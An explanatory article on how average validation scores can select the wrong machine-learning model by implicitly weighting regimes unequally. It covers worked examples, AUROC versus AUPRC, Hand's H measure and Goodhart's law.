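# How an average validation score can select the wrong model when it weights some kinds of case more than others

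## What does it mean for a validation score to weight regimes unequally?

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a developer chooses which of several models trained for the same task to keep. These models, called candidates, may differ in design, in their hyperparameters (settings the developer fixes before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network), or only in how long they trained. The developer usually compares candidates by a validation score, typically their average error on data not used in training, and keeps the one with the best score.

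When a validation score averages over several kinds of case, some kinds usually count for more than others, because they are more numerous or because their errors are numerically larger. The average does not show how much each kind contributed. The model with the best score may therefore have been selected for its performance on a kind of case the developer cared little about, and may do poorly on the kind that mattered.

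### The selection rule

Tennenholtz, Zahavy and Mannor (2018), in *Train on Validation*, give the standard form of the rule. The developer divides the data into a training set and a validation set. Training adjusts each model's internal parameters to make the loss small on the training set. The loss ℓ(h, z) is a number for how badly model h did on case z, and squared error is a common choice. The validation set then serves for comparison. With n validation cases z₁ to zₙ, the average validation loss of model h is

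L(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h, z₁) + ℓ(h, z₂) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)]

and the rule is to choose

h* = arg min L(h), taken over all the candidates,

which means the candidate whose average validation loss is lowest.

The rule is sound if the developer wants to reduce average loss. In *Distributional regression*, Dombry and Zaoui (2024) studied it for models that forecast a whole probability distribution. They defined regret as the selected candidate's true average loss over all possible cases, minus that of the best candidate. They proved that the expected regret is at most 8√(c log(2M)/N) for M candidates and N validation cases, where c depends on how widely the outcomes and predictions spread. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this bound by a factor of only about 1.6, and using a hundred times more validation data cuts it to a tenth. But the theorem also defines the best candidate by average loss,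 so if the wrong candidate has the lowest average, a larger validation set makes the developer more likely to choose it.

### Regimes and their weights

A regime is a set of cases on which candidate models may behave differently than they do on other cases. It might be a group of patients, inputs with a certain level of noise, or all the cases whose true values lie between a thousand and a million. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) defines the loss within a group as the expected loss given that a case belongs to that group. This can be estimated by averaging the losses on the group's cases.

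Call that quantity Lₖ for regime k, and suppose that nₖ of the n validation cases fall in regime k. If every case belongs to exactly one regime, regrouping the terms of the plain average gives L = Σ (nₖ/n) Lₖ. The average over cases was a weighted sum over regimes all along, with each regime's share of the data as its weight. More generally, an aggregate score has the form

S = Σ wₖ Lₖ

where wₖ is the weight on regime k. A developer who averages the regimes' own scores, for example, sets every wₖ to the same value. Often nobody has set the weights deliberately, and they follow from the counts, the units or the formula of the metric; they are then implicit weights. Equal values of wₖ do not guarantee equal influence either, since a regime whose losses run into the hundreds will swamp one whose losses are fractions.

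Loss is also harder to measure precisely on a small regime. Zhang and colleagues use a bound, due to Tosh and Hsu, on the gap between a group's measured loss and its true loss. The bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases in the group, so a regime with a hundredth of the cases has a bound ten times as wide. Giving a rare regime more weight in S therefore also gives more weight to a noisier estimate.

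The designer's priorities form a second set of weights. The intended goal is G = Σ vₖ Lₖ, where vₖ is how much regime k matters to the people who will use the model. Some goals, such as a minimum standard for every patient group, do not fit this form, but the weighted sum is the simplest case. The aggregate score S is then a measurable proxy for G. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) call it an inversion when the aggregate score favours one of two candidates and a judgement of their validity favours the other.

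For candidates P and Q, let dₖ be Q's loss in regime k minus P's. Q has the better score when Σ wₖdₖ is negative, and P serves the goal better when Σ vₖdₖ is positive. An inversion occurs when both are true. If no weights are negative, this can happen only when Q is better in some regimes and worse in others, because a candidate that is better in every regime wins whatever the weights are.

How far S departs from G can depend on which data the developer holds out. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, compared the ranking of models by validation loss with their ranking by mean score on a suite of benchmarks. The agreement score was 42% when the validation data were held-out documents from the training corpus, and between 87% and 94% with other validation sets. The higher figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, since the developers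 had chosen the code data for its agreement with programming benchmarks, and one of the other sets consisted of benchmark data. The low figure is more informative because held-out training documents are the conventional choice.

### A worked example

Suppose a model must predict some quantity in two regimes, with equally many validation cases in each. In regime A the true values have a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). In regime B they have a variance of 10,000, so that a typical value lies about 100 units from the mean. Two candidates have these average squared errors:

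| | Candidate P | Candidate Q |
|---|---|---|
| Regime A (variance 1) | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Regime B (variance 10,000) | 400 | 380 |
| Plain average | 200.005 | 190.125 |
| Average after dividing by variance | 0.025 | 0.144 |

Q wins on the plain average, 190.125 against P's 200.005, although its error in regime A is 25 times P's and its error in regime B is only 5% lower. Regime A barely affects the average. Q's error there is only 0.25, so a rise of less than 0.07% in its error in B would cancel the gain from eliminating it.

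Dividing each error by its regime's variance reverses the order and puts P ahead of Q. A model that always predicted the regime's mean would have an average squared error equal to the variance, so the divided error is the share of the variation that a model fails to account for. That share is 1% in A and 4% in B for P, and 25% in A and 3.8% in B for Q. The averages are 2.5% for P and 14.4% for Q.

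Dividing by the variance is also a choice of weights, so the second ranking is not automatically the correct one. The plain average puts a weight of 1/2 on each regime's squared error, while the divided version keeps 1/2 for A and puts 1/20,000 on B. Which ranking is right depends on how much errors in each regime matter. Suppose an electricity company forecasts demand for a village (A) and a city (B), and its costs grow with the squared error at the same rate in both places. It should choose Q, which lowers the squared error by 20 in the city and raises it by only 0.24 in the village. If the company has instead promised each place a forecast that follows its own ups and downs, P is the better choice because Q fails to do this for the village. The company can choose between them without settling its weights exactly. It only has to decide whether a given squared error matters more than about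 83 times as much in the village as in the city, since the two candidates tie at that ratio.

Sometimes a model's purpose is clear enough to settle whether a weighting is appropriate. *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (2025) concerns models that predict how well different optimisation algorithms will do on a problem, so that a user can pick the best one. The test problems had very different scales. When the models predicted the precision each algorithm would reach and were scored by mean squared error, a model whose only input was the problem's scale clearly beat the baseline. The advantage disappeared on a measure that ignored scale and compared the predicted order of the algorithms with the true order. The model had learned how large the precision values would be, which lowered its squared error but doesn't help a user choose an algorithm.

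In other cases the answer depends on what the developer wants. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) examined direct preference optimisation, which tunes language models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The appropriate learning rate, which controls the size of each update, depended on whether the target was static capability, chat quality or an explicit combination of the two.

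### Weights in training and weights in selection

A designer can weight regimes in the training loss or in the validation score, and the two are easy to confuse. Weights in the training loss affect what each candidate model learns, while weights in the validation score determine which trained candidate is selected. Changing the validation weights can therefore change which model people use without retraining any of them.

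*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) treats weighting the training loss and weighting the validation errors separately. Its setting is covariate shift, in which the inputs a model receives in use are distributed differently from those in its training data. In 2000, Shimodaira multiplied each training case's loss by the ratio p_use(x)/p_train(x), which measures how much more common an input x is in use than in training. In 2007, Sugiyama and colleagues applied the same ratio to the validation errors in cross-validation, a procedure in which different parts of the data take turns as the validation set. Either weighting can be used without the other. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains, ordinary cross-validation gives a biased estimate under covariate shift, and the weighted version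 removes the bias as the sample grows.

Selection can also use information that training lacked. In the setting of *ProME* (2026), only the validation cases have group labels, so the developer cannot directly weight the groups during training but can still weight them when choosing a model.

The second step can have a large effect. In experiments with *GRIT* (2025), a training method meant to make models robust to changed conditions, selection by worst-group accuracy usually kept checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) from the first seven passes through the data. Selection by accuracy weighted as in the training data typically kept checkpoints from passes 35 to 100. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification* also cites a 2021 result of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz: when all methods used the same selection procedure, carefully tuned training on plain average loss matched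 most of the algorithms designed for new domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete without its selection method. Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023), in *Hyperparameter Tuning and Model Evaluation in Causal Effect Estimation*, reached a similar conclusion by studying models that estimate the effect of a treatment. They rated the evaluation metric as the most important choice, ahead of the estimator and the learning method, because it guides how everything else is tuned.

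*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selecting a model by the target metric gives the best results on that metric. The study used 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, and varied the training loss, the selection criterion and the target metric independently. The target metrics included accuracy, which counts every case equally and so favours common classes, and macro-F1, which scores each class separately and weights them all equally. When training ran to its planned end and the criterion only ranked the checkpoints, selecting by the target metric often did as well as selecting by a validation loss, or better. When the criterion also decided when to stop training, it affected which checkpoints existed to choose from, and selecting by the target metric sometimes lost more performance. No criterion was best throughout.

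### Goodhart's law

Trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to use measures of the money supply to guide policy, and each tended to pick the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical pattern will tend to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke and had only limited observation to support it. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", which it published in 1976 with others from the conference.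 The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into several kinds of failure.

Picking the highest-scoring model puts pressure on the validation score even if nobody adjusts a model in response to it, and the pressure grows with the number of candidates. *The Little Scientist* (2026) scored 114 one-shot attempts at a genomics problem on a proxy metric and then on a fuller benchmark. The two scores rose together through most of the pool, but the attempt with the highest proxy score was pathological, and the larger the pool, the worse the winner did on the benchmark. A second pool of 83 attempts had no such pathological member, and there the winner's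 benchmark score rose with the size of the pool and then levelled off.

We still need to settle whether unequal weights are an instance of Goodhart's law or a different fault, and how they arise when nobody chose them. The evidence on how often they have caused the wrong choice of model in practice comes from medicine, materials science, weather forecasting, language models, reward models, image generators, and AI agents that search for the highest score. The remaining questions are about remedies: whether dividing by a baseline fixes the weights, how to score predictions of rare events without rewarding false alarms, and whether selecting by the worst group works better than selecting by the average.

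## Where do the unequal weights come from?

Implicit weights commonly come from the number of cases in each regime, the units or size of the quantity being predicted, a few cases with extreme losses, and the metric's formula. In all four, a regime gains influence by contributing more to the differences between the candidates' scores, which is easily confused with contributing more to the scores themselves.

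### Influence depends on how far candidates differ

A regime can make up most of an aggregate score and still have no effect on which candidate wins. If every candidate's loss in regime A goes up by 100, every aggregate score S = Σ wₖLₖ goes up by 100 times the weight on A, and the candidates stay in the same order. A regime can change the order only through its weight multiplied by its spread, which is how much the candidates' losses in that regime differ.

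The variance of S across the candidates gives a way to divide up the influence. Because S is the sum of the terms wₖLₖ, its variance is the sum of each term's covariance with S (covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together). This gives

influence share of regime k = Cov(wₖLₖ, S) / Var(S)

and the shares add up to 1. Here are three candidates and two regimes, each with a weight of 1/2:

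| | X | Y | Z | Part of the average score | Influence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in regime A | 50 | 51 | 52 | 91% | −33% |
| Loss in regime B | 9 | 5 | 1 | 9% | 133% |
| Aggregate score S | 29.5 | 28 | 26.5 | | |

Regime A supplies 91% of the average score, but the score selects Z, the worst of the three candidates in that regime. A negative share means that candidates with better aggregate scores tended to do worse in that regime. With only two candidates, a regime's share is its weighted difference divided by the difference in S. For the forecasts in the previous section, the shares are −1% for the village and 101% for the city.

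Each regime's share of the variance depends on which candidates are in the pool. A few broken candidates that fail badly in one regime can make it account for nearly all the variance, even if the good candidates differ mainly in another. The shares are therefore worth recomputing for the leading candidates alone.

### The number of cases

Suppose a developer takes a plain average over scans from 900 adults and 100 children. Candidate X gets 90 adults and 10 children wrong, an error rate of 10% in both groups. Candidate Y gets 72 adults and 25 children wrong, or 8% and 25%. Y has the better average, with 97 errors to X's 100. A gain of one percentage point on adults offsets a loss of nine points on children because there are nine times as many adults.

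Y may still be the right choice. If the hospital sees nine adults for every child, and an error harms a child as much as an adult, the average weights the harm correctly. The weights are harder to defend when the mix of cases reflects which records were easiest to collect.

### Units and size

Some laboratories report blood glucose in millimoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre. One millimole per litre is about 18 milligrams per decilitre, so the same error is about 18 times as large in the second unit, and its square is about 324 times as large. If a developer pools records from two hospitals that use different units without converting them, the model with the lower error on the milligram records will almost always get the better average score.

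Converting the units removes that problem, but regimes can also differ in the size of the true values. If a model is typically off by 10%, its squared error on values near 1,000 will be about 10,000 times its squared error on values near 10. With absolute error the ratio is about 100, so switching between the two measures changes the relative weights by a factor of 100. When the true values span several orders of magnitude, the ranking can depend almost entirely on the largest ones.

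### A few extreme losses

Most classifiers output a probability for each class, and developers often score them by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, a probability of 0.3 gives 1.20, and a probability of one in a million gives 13.8. The loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh hundreds of ordinary cases.

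For example, two checkpoints from the same training run might be scored on 1,000 validation cases in two classes. The earlier checkpoint classifies 900 cases correctly, assigning a probability of 0.8 to the true class each time, and assigns 0.3 to the true class in the other 100. Its average loss is 0.32. The later checkpoint classifies 920 cases correctly, assigning 0.95 to the true class each time. It assigns the true class 0.3 in 60 of its 80 mistakes and one in a million in the other 20. Its average loss is 0.40. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the average loss rises by almost a quarter, and the 20 cases given one in a million, 2% of the total, account for 70% of the later checkpoint's loss.

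Selecting by loss keeps the earlier checkpoint. That is sensible if people will act on the probabilities, because the later checkpoint gives odds of a million to one against outcomes that happen in 2% of cases. The earlier checkpoint is the wrong choice if people will use only the predicted class.

Venter, Theunissen and Davel described this pattern in neural networks in 2020. According to Apicella and colleagues, validation loss could rise while accuracy held steady or improved, because a small subset of cases had extremely large losses. Apicella and colleagues' 2026 study of checkpoint selection, whose general findings appear in the previous section, gives an idea of how much the choice of criterion can reduce the selected model's performance.

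The researchers trained each network with cross-entropy, PolyLoss or C-Loss as its loss. PolyLoss adds a term to cross-entropy and, like cross-entropy, has no upper limit. C-Loss levels off, so no single case can add more than a fixed amount to the loss. The networks for tabular data had one hidden layer and between 0.3 and 50 parameters per training case, and they trained for 20,000 epochs (passes through the data). For images, the researchers used ResNet-50, a standard deep network. In each run, they compared the selected checkpoint's test result with the best test result of any checkpoint in that run, and expressed the shortfall as a percentage of the best. They did this once with every checkpoint available and once with early stopping, which ended training when the criterion had not improved for 20 epochs.

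The table covers networks trained on cross-entropy. Each figure is the 95th percentile of the shortfall across runs.

| Data and target metric | Full run: by cross-entropy | Full run: by C-Loss | Full run: by target metric | Early stopping: by cross-entropy | Early stopping: by C-Loss | Early stopping: by target metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, accuracy | 18.3% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 18.3% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
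| Images, macro-F1 | 21.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 21.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5% | 19.3% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2% | 21.8% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 38.7% | 43.4% |

On images, selecting by cross-entropy could lose 18% of the attainable accuracy and selecting by PolyLoss 15.5%, compared with less than 2% for selecting by accuracy or by C-Loss. We would expect this pattern if a few extreme losses were driving the selection, because cross-entropy and PolyLoss have no upper limit and C-Loss does. But the experiment did not isolate extreme losses as the cause, and on the tabular datasets C-Loss was a worse guide to accuracy than cross-entropy when the full run was available.

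On tabular data, selecting by macro-F1 gave the smallest shortfall in macro-F1 when every checkpoint was available, but the largest when the selection criterion was also used to stop training early. A likely reason is that macro-F1 changes only when the predicted class of some case changes. It can therefore stay flat for 20 epochs while the loss is still falling, and training then ends too soon. The most extreme result came from image networks trained on C-Loss, where stopping by macro-F1 left a shortfall of 97%, compared with 4% when macro-F1 was used to select from all the checkpoints of the full run.

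These percentages somewhat overstate what a better criterion could have saved, because each tabular run is compared with the best of up to 20,000 test results, and that best result is partly due to luck.

### The formula of the metric

A metric's formula can make some cases count for more than others, even with equal numbers of cases, the same units and no extreme losses. The best-studied example is a pair of metrics for models that rank cases by how likely they are to be positive, for instance to have a disease. A user turns the ranking into decisions by setting a threshold and flagging every case that scores above it.

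The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of positive cases that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest traces out two curves. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows what true positive rate the model reaches at each false positive rate. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and AUPRC is the area under it.

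AUROC and AUPRC can rank candidates in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten cases, two of them positive. Candidate X ranks the positives 1st and 6th, and candidate Y ranks them 2nd and 4th. Of the 16 pairs of one positive and one negative, X puts 12 in the right order and Y puts 13, so Y has the higher AUROC (0.81 against 0.75). Average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, is the mean of the precision measured at each positive. It is higher for X, at (1/1 + 2/6)/2 = 0.67, than for Y, at (1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.50.

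McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived the difference exactly. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive case, used as a threshold. Let FPR(t) be the false positive rate at that threshold, and let F(t) be the model's firing rate there, meaning the share of all cases that score above t. With E standing for the average over positive cases, their Theorem 1 is:

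AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(negative) × E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

The second line follows from the definition of precision. The share of flagged cases that are negative is P(negative) × FPR(t) / F(t), and precision is 1 minus that share.

The proportion of negatives in the data, P(negative), is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect their order. The unequal weights come from dividing by the firing rate, the proportion of cases the model flags. AUPRC multiplies the false positive rate by 100 at a threshold where the model flags 1% of cases, but by only 2 where the model flags half of them. A given false positive rate therefore counts 50 times as much at the strict threshold as at the lenient one, while in AUROC it counts the same at both.

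In Theorem 2, McDermott and colleagues restate this in terms of individual mistakes. They define a mistake as a negative case ranked immediately above a positive one, and they repair it by swapping the two. Every repair raises AUROC by the same amount, but a repair near the top of the ranking raises AUPRC by more than one lower down. Candidate Y above has two mistakes, and repairing either raises its AUROC by 1/16. Repairing the one at the top of the list raises its average precision by 0.25, while repairing the other raises it by 0.08.

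The theorem's claim about AUPRC usually holds, but there are exceptions that the theorem does not allow for. Moving a positive from rank r + 1 to rank r raises average precision in proportion to the new precision at rank r divided by r + 1. Fixing a mistake higher up the list therefore raises average precision more, as long as precision does not increase further down. In a list of four negatives, then five positives, one negative and one positive, precision does increase, and fixing the lower mistake raises average precision slightly more (0.0091 against 0.0083). The published proof leaves out the small change in firing rate that the swap causes. A reasonably good model puts most positives near the top, so precision usually falls down the list and the exceptions matter little in practice.

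### Which groups benefit from selection by AUPRC

Theorem 3 applies the same reasoning to two groups of people, one of which has far fewer positives. It assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated for that group, so that, for example, 30% of the group's members with a score of 0.3 are positive. As the group's prevalence (its share of positives) approaches zero, the mistake whose correction would raise AUPRC the most involves only members of the other group, with probability approaching 1.

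The unequal weights arise because a calibrated model rarely gives high scores in a group where positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues show that the share of cases scoring above a threshold τ is at most the prevalence divided by τ. With a prevalence of 1%, no more than 2% of the group can score above 0.5. The top of the ranking, where correcting mistakes raises AUPRC the most, then consists almost entirely of the group with more positives. The theorem describes a limiting case, so it doesn't establish how large the difference in prevalence must be before this matters. The researchers also list the assumption of perfect calibration among its largest limitations.

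The first test used 20 random artificial datasets, with a prevalence of 5% in one group and 1% in the other and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. Each step improved the scores and was chosen by its effect on either overall AUROC or overall AUPRC. One version used 200 cases per group and repaired a single mistake at each of 50 steps. Under AUPRC the group with more positives improved more, while under AUROC both groups improved about equally. This is weak evidence for the theorems, however, because the AUPRC procedure simply repaired the highest-scoring mistake each time, which assumes Theorem 2 rather than testing it.

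The other version is more informative. At each of 25 steps, the researchers shuffled the ranking at random, moving each score by at most three places, and kept whichever of 15 shuffles (20 according to the appendix) scored best on the metric they were selecting by. A shuffle could improve one part of the ranking and damage another, as a real change to a model can. Selecting by AUPRC pushed the AUROC of the group with fewer positives below its starting value, while selecting by AUROC improved both groups together. Each group had only 100 cases, so the group with 1% prevalence had about one positive per dataset. Its AUROC in each dataset therefore depended on where that one person ranked, which makes the averages over 20 datasets more trustworthy than any single result.

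Real data gave a milder result. McDermott and colleagues used four public datasets to predict income above $50,000, reoffending within two years, passing the bar exam, or death in intensive care. They split each dataset by sex and by race, which gave eight comparisons, and balanced the sizes of the two groups in each. They then trained XGBoost models, which combine decision trees, using ten weightings of the groups and 50 random settings for each weighting. For each comparison, they checked whether models with a higher validation AUPRC also had a larger gap in test AUROC between the higher-prevalence group and the other group. They also checked whether this link was stronger than the one between validation AUROC and the same gap.

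The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. Where the prevalences differed more, AUPRC was more closely linked to a gap in favour of the group with more positives. Across the eight comparisons, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the ratio of prevalences (p = 0.002). However, the eight comparisons came from only four datasets, and those from the same dataset are not independent. The ratios were also modest, ranging from about 1.01 for men and women taking the bar exam to 2.8 for men and women in the income data, compared with 5 in the artificial experiment. The study measured correlations across a pool of models and did not report how much worse off a group would be if a developer selected a model by AUPRC.

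### When AUPRC's weighting is the right one

Sometimes only the top of the ranking matters. McDermott and colleagues give the example of a drug developer who ranks a library of molecules and can afford to test only the most promising in the laboratory. A false positive at the top of the list wastes an expensive test, but a mistake halfway down changes nothing. AUPRC's weights suit this task, and there are no groups of people to treat fairly. The weights suit early cancer screening poorly. Missed patients are the main concern there, so the threshold is likely to be low, and the mistakes that matter are those at low scores, which count least in AUPRC.

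But researchers usually choose AUPRC because they believe it is the better metric when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues used language models and a manual check to search more than 1.5 million papers, and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

The practice has continued. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, still describes the precision-recall curve as often more informative when one class is rare. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selected the classifier for its final test by validation AUPRC because many abnormalities are rare. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* made AUPRC one of its two main metrics, partly because it penalises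 false positives more heavily than AUROC does in imbalanced data. Theorem 1 confirms this when positives are rare. The order of the candidate models changes because the extra penalty is greatest for false positives at the top of the ranking; an equal increase for all false positives would leave that order unchanged.

Medical statisticians have also rejected the general claim. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 performance measures and found no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when positives are rare. They object that AUPRC mixes how well a model separates positives from negatives with how useful it is for decisions, and that it does not directly account for true negatives, the healthy people whom the model correctly classifies as negative. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC also depends on prevalence.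 A model that ranks people at random has an AUPRC of about 0.05 in a group with 5% positives and about 0.01 in a group with 1%. For this reason *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across patient groups, warns against comparing AUPRC between groups with different prevalences.

### Does AUROC have hidden weights too?

AUROC counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but Hand (2009) argued in *Measuring classifier performance* that it also places implicit weights on the severity of the two kinds of error, and that these weights differ from one model to the next.

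His argument starts from the decisions people make with a model. Letting a fraudulent payment through and blocking an honest one usually have different costs. If the ratio of the two costs is known, a developer can choose the threshold that minimizes the total cost of the model's errors. If the ratio is unknown, the developer can average this minimum cost over the ratios that seem likely. Hand proved that 1 − AUROC is proportional to such an average, in which the thresholds follow the distribution of the model's own scores. But each threshold is the best one for a particular cost ratio, and that ratio depends on the model. Selecting by AUROC therefore amounts to assuming different likely cost ratios for different models.

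Hand illustrated this with two artificial ROC curves, both with an AUROC of 0.75. The implied distribution for one curve puts a weight of about 0.7 on the two errors being equally serious, and the distribution for the other puts no weight on that. He called this absurd, because the relative seriousness of two errors depends on the problem, not on which model makes them. He proposed replacing AUROC with the H measure, which averages over the same distribution of relative seriousness for every model. By default, this distribution is symmetric and centred on the two errors being equally serious.

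The two measures can disagree on real data. To predict which bank customers would be good or bad risks, Hand built two simple models that used different facts about each customer. The second model had the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567), but the first had the higher H value (0.038 against 0.035). Both models were barely better than chance and Hand gave no margins of error, so the example proves that the ranking can reverse but doesn't show that this matters much.

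Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that users always find the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic, because users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They supposed instead that the user picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, and that all cost proportions are equally likely. The distribution of costs is then the same for every model, and the expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises. When the two classes are equally large and the loss is on the same scale as the error rate, the expected loss is (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4. Even a model with a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because a randomly chosen threshold can still misclassify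 cases. They also pointed out that the H measure is a variant of an existing measure, the area under the cost curve.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, restated the objection without mentioning costs. Suppose every model's scores are true probabilities, so that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of belonging to the class. AUROC is then a linear function of the share of cases classified correctly, averaged over thresholds drawn from the model's own scores. If one model has many scores near 0.9 and another has almost none, the average gives thresholds near 0.9 much more weight for the first model, although the probability at which a user should act does not depend on the model. The same objection applies to the random thresholds of Flach and colleagues, which are drawn from the same mixture of scores.

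*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) explains that the objection holds only if the decision about each case depends solely on that case's score and the threshold. A screening programme with money to follow up a fixed proportion of people does not meet this condition, because whether one person is followed up depends on how everyone else scored. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUROC treats all models alike in that setting. But it does so by assuming that every proportion from none to all is equally likely, which they think is seldom if ever appropriate.

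Both sides agree that AUROC, read as the probability of ranking a positive above a negative, means the same thing for every model, so a developer who wants the best overall ranking can select by it. The dispute matters to a developer who uses AUROC as a stand-in for the average loss from decisions, because the candidate with the best overall ranking may not make the fewest serious errors at the thresholds people will use. The weights would not matter if one candidate's ROC curve lay above the others everywhere, just as they do not matter when one candidate is better in every regime, but that seems to be uncommon. Hand cites a 1998 comparison by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi in which a single classifier's curve was highest throughout on only one of ten datasets.

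A developer who has some idea how much worse one kind of error is than another can build that into the score directly. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC together with a measure such as net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives multiplied by an agreed weight. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a risk threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated, so net benefit subtracts one ninth of a point for each false positive. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40%, which correspond to accepting between 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations per malignant tumour, so their explicit weights differed by a factor of more than 12. If one of two candidate models has the higher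 net benefit over that whole range, the developer can choose it without settling the disagreement.

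## Is this an instance of Goodhart's law?

Wrong weights are a fault in the proxy, whereas Goodhart's law concerns what happens when someone optimises a faulty proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse. A score that gives children's scans too little weight can rank two models in the wrong order even if nobody uses it to select a model. The fault causes a loss when someone selects a model by the score, and the size of the loss depends largely on whether models that do well on one kind of case tend to do badly on another.

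### The four types

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional type, the proxy equals the goal plus noise. A candidate with a very high score probably owes part of it to luck, so its true value is predictably lower than its score. In the extremal type, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes that selection reaches. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so measured speed is no longer a good guide to damage.

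The causal type arises when the person using the proxy intervenes and breaks its link with the goal, as a teacher does by changing pupils' grades. The adversarial type involves a second agent with different goals. The usual example is the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Only the regressional and extremal types can apply when a developer chooses from a fixed list of trained models, because that choice involves no intervention and no second agent. The causal type can also apply if the developer retrains models to raise the score, and the adversarial type can apply if a supplier tunes its model for the regime it knows dominates a buyer's test.

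Wrong weights most resemble the regressional type. Manheim and Garrabrant include a case in which several factors affect the proxy but only some matter to the goal, so the others act as extra noise. But the discrepancy that wrong weights create is not random. For each candidate, it equals Σ(wₖ − vₖ)Lₖ, which would stay the same if the developer measured everything again. Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional effects are unavoidable with an inexact proxy, whereas a developer who knows the losses in each regime and the priorities vₖ can calculate this discrepancy and remove it by changing the weights.

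Extremal Goodhart fits when regimes conflict only among the best candidates. Across a broad pool, better-trained models may do better in every regime, so the weights hardly affect which model is selected. Among the best candidates, which have already made the easy improvements, improving in one regime may mean doing worse in another, so the choice of model depends more on the weights.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a study of agents trained on faulty rewards, has a more exact name for the fault, "misweighting", which means that a proxy covers the same things as the goal but gives them different relative importance. The paper distinguishes this from measuring the wrong things and from measuring the right things over too narrow a range, such as measuring traffic speed only on highways.

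### Selection with the wrong weights

A simple model shows how much damage misweighting can do. Let x_A and x_B be a candidate's quality in regimes A and B, in standard deviations above the average candidate, so that higher is better. The proxy is

M = 0.1x_A + x_B

and the goal is the plain sum, G = x_A + x_B. Suppose that x_A and x_B follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The best of 100 candidates then lies on average κ = 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, and its expected quality in each regime is κ times that regime's covariance with M, divided by the standard deviation of M:

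x_A of the winner = κ(0.1 + r)/√(1.01 + 0.2r)

x_B of the winner = κ(1 + 0.1r)/√(1.01 + 0.2r)

| Correlation r | Winner's x_A | Winner's x_B | Winner's G | G if selected by G itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.50 | 3.93 | 4.34 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 2.74 | 3.55 |
| −0.5 | −1.05 | 2.50 | 1.45 | 2.51 |

If the regimes are unrelated, the wrong weights select a winner that is barely better than average in A and has 77% of the improvement in G that the right weights would have given. If the regimes trade off so that r is below −0.1, the negative of the ratio of the two weights, the winner is worse in A than a candidate picked at random. A developer who has results for each regime can estimate r across the pool of candidates before choosing.

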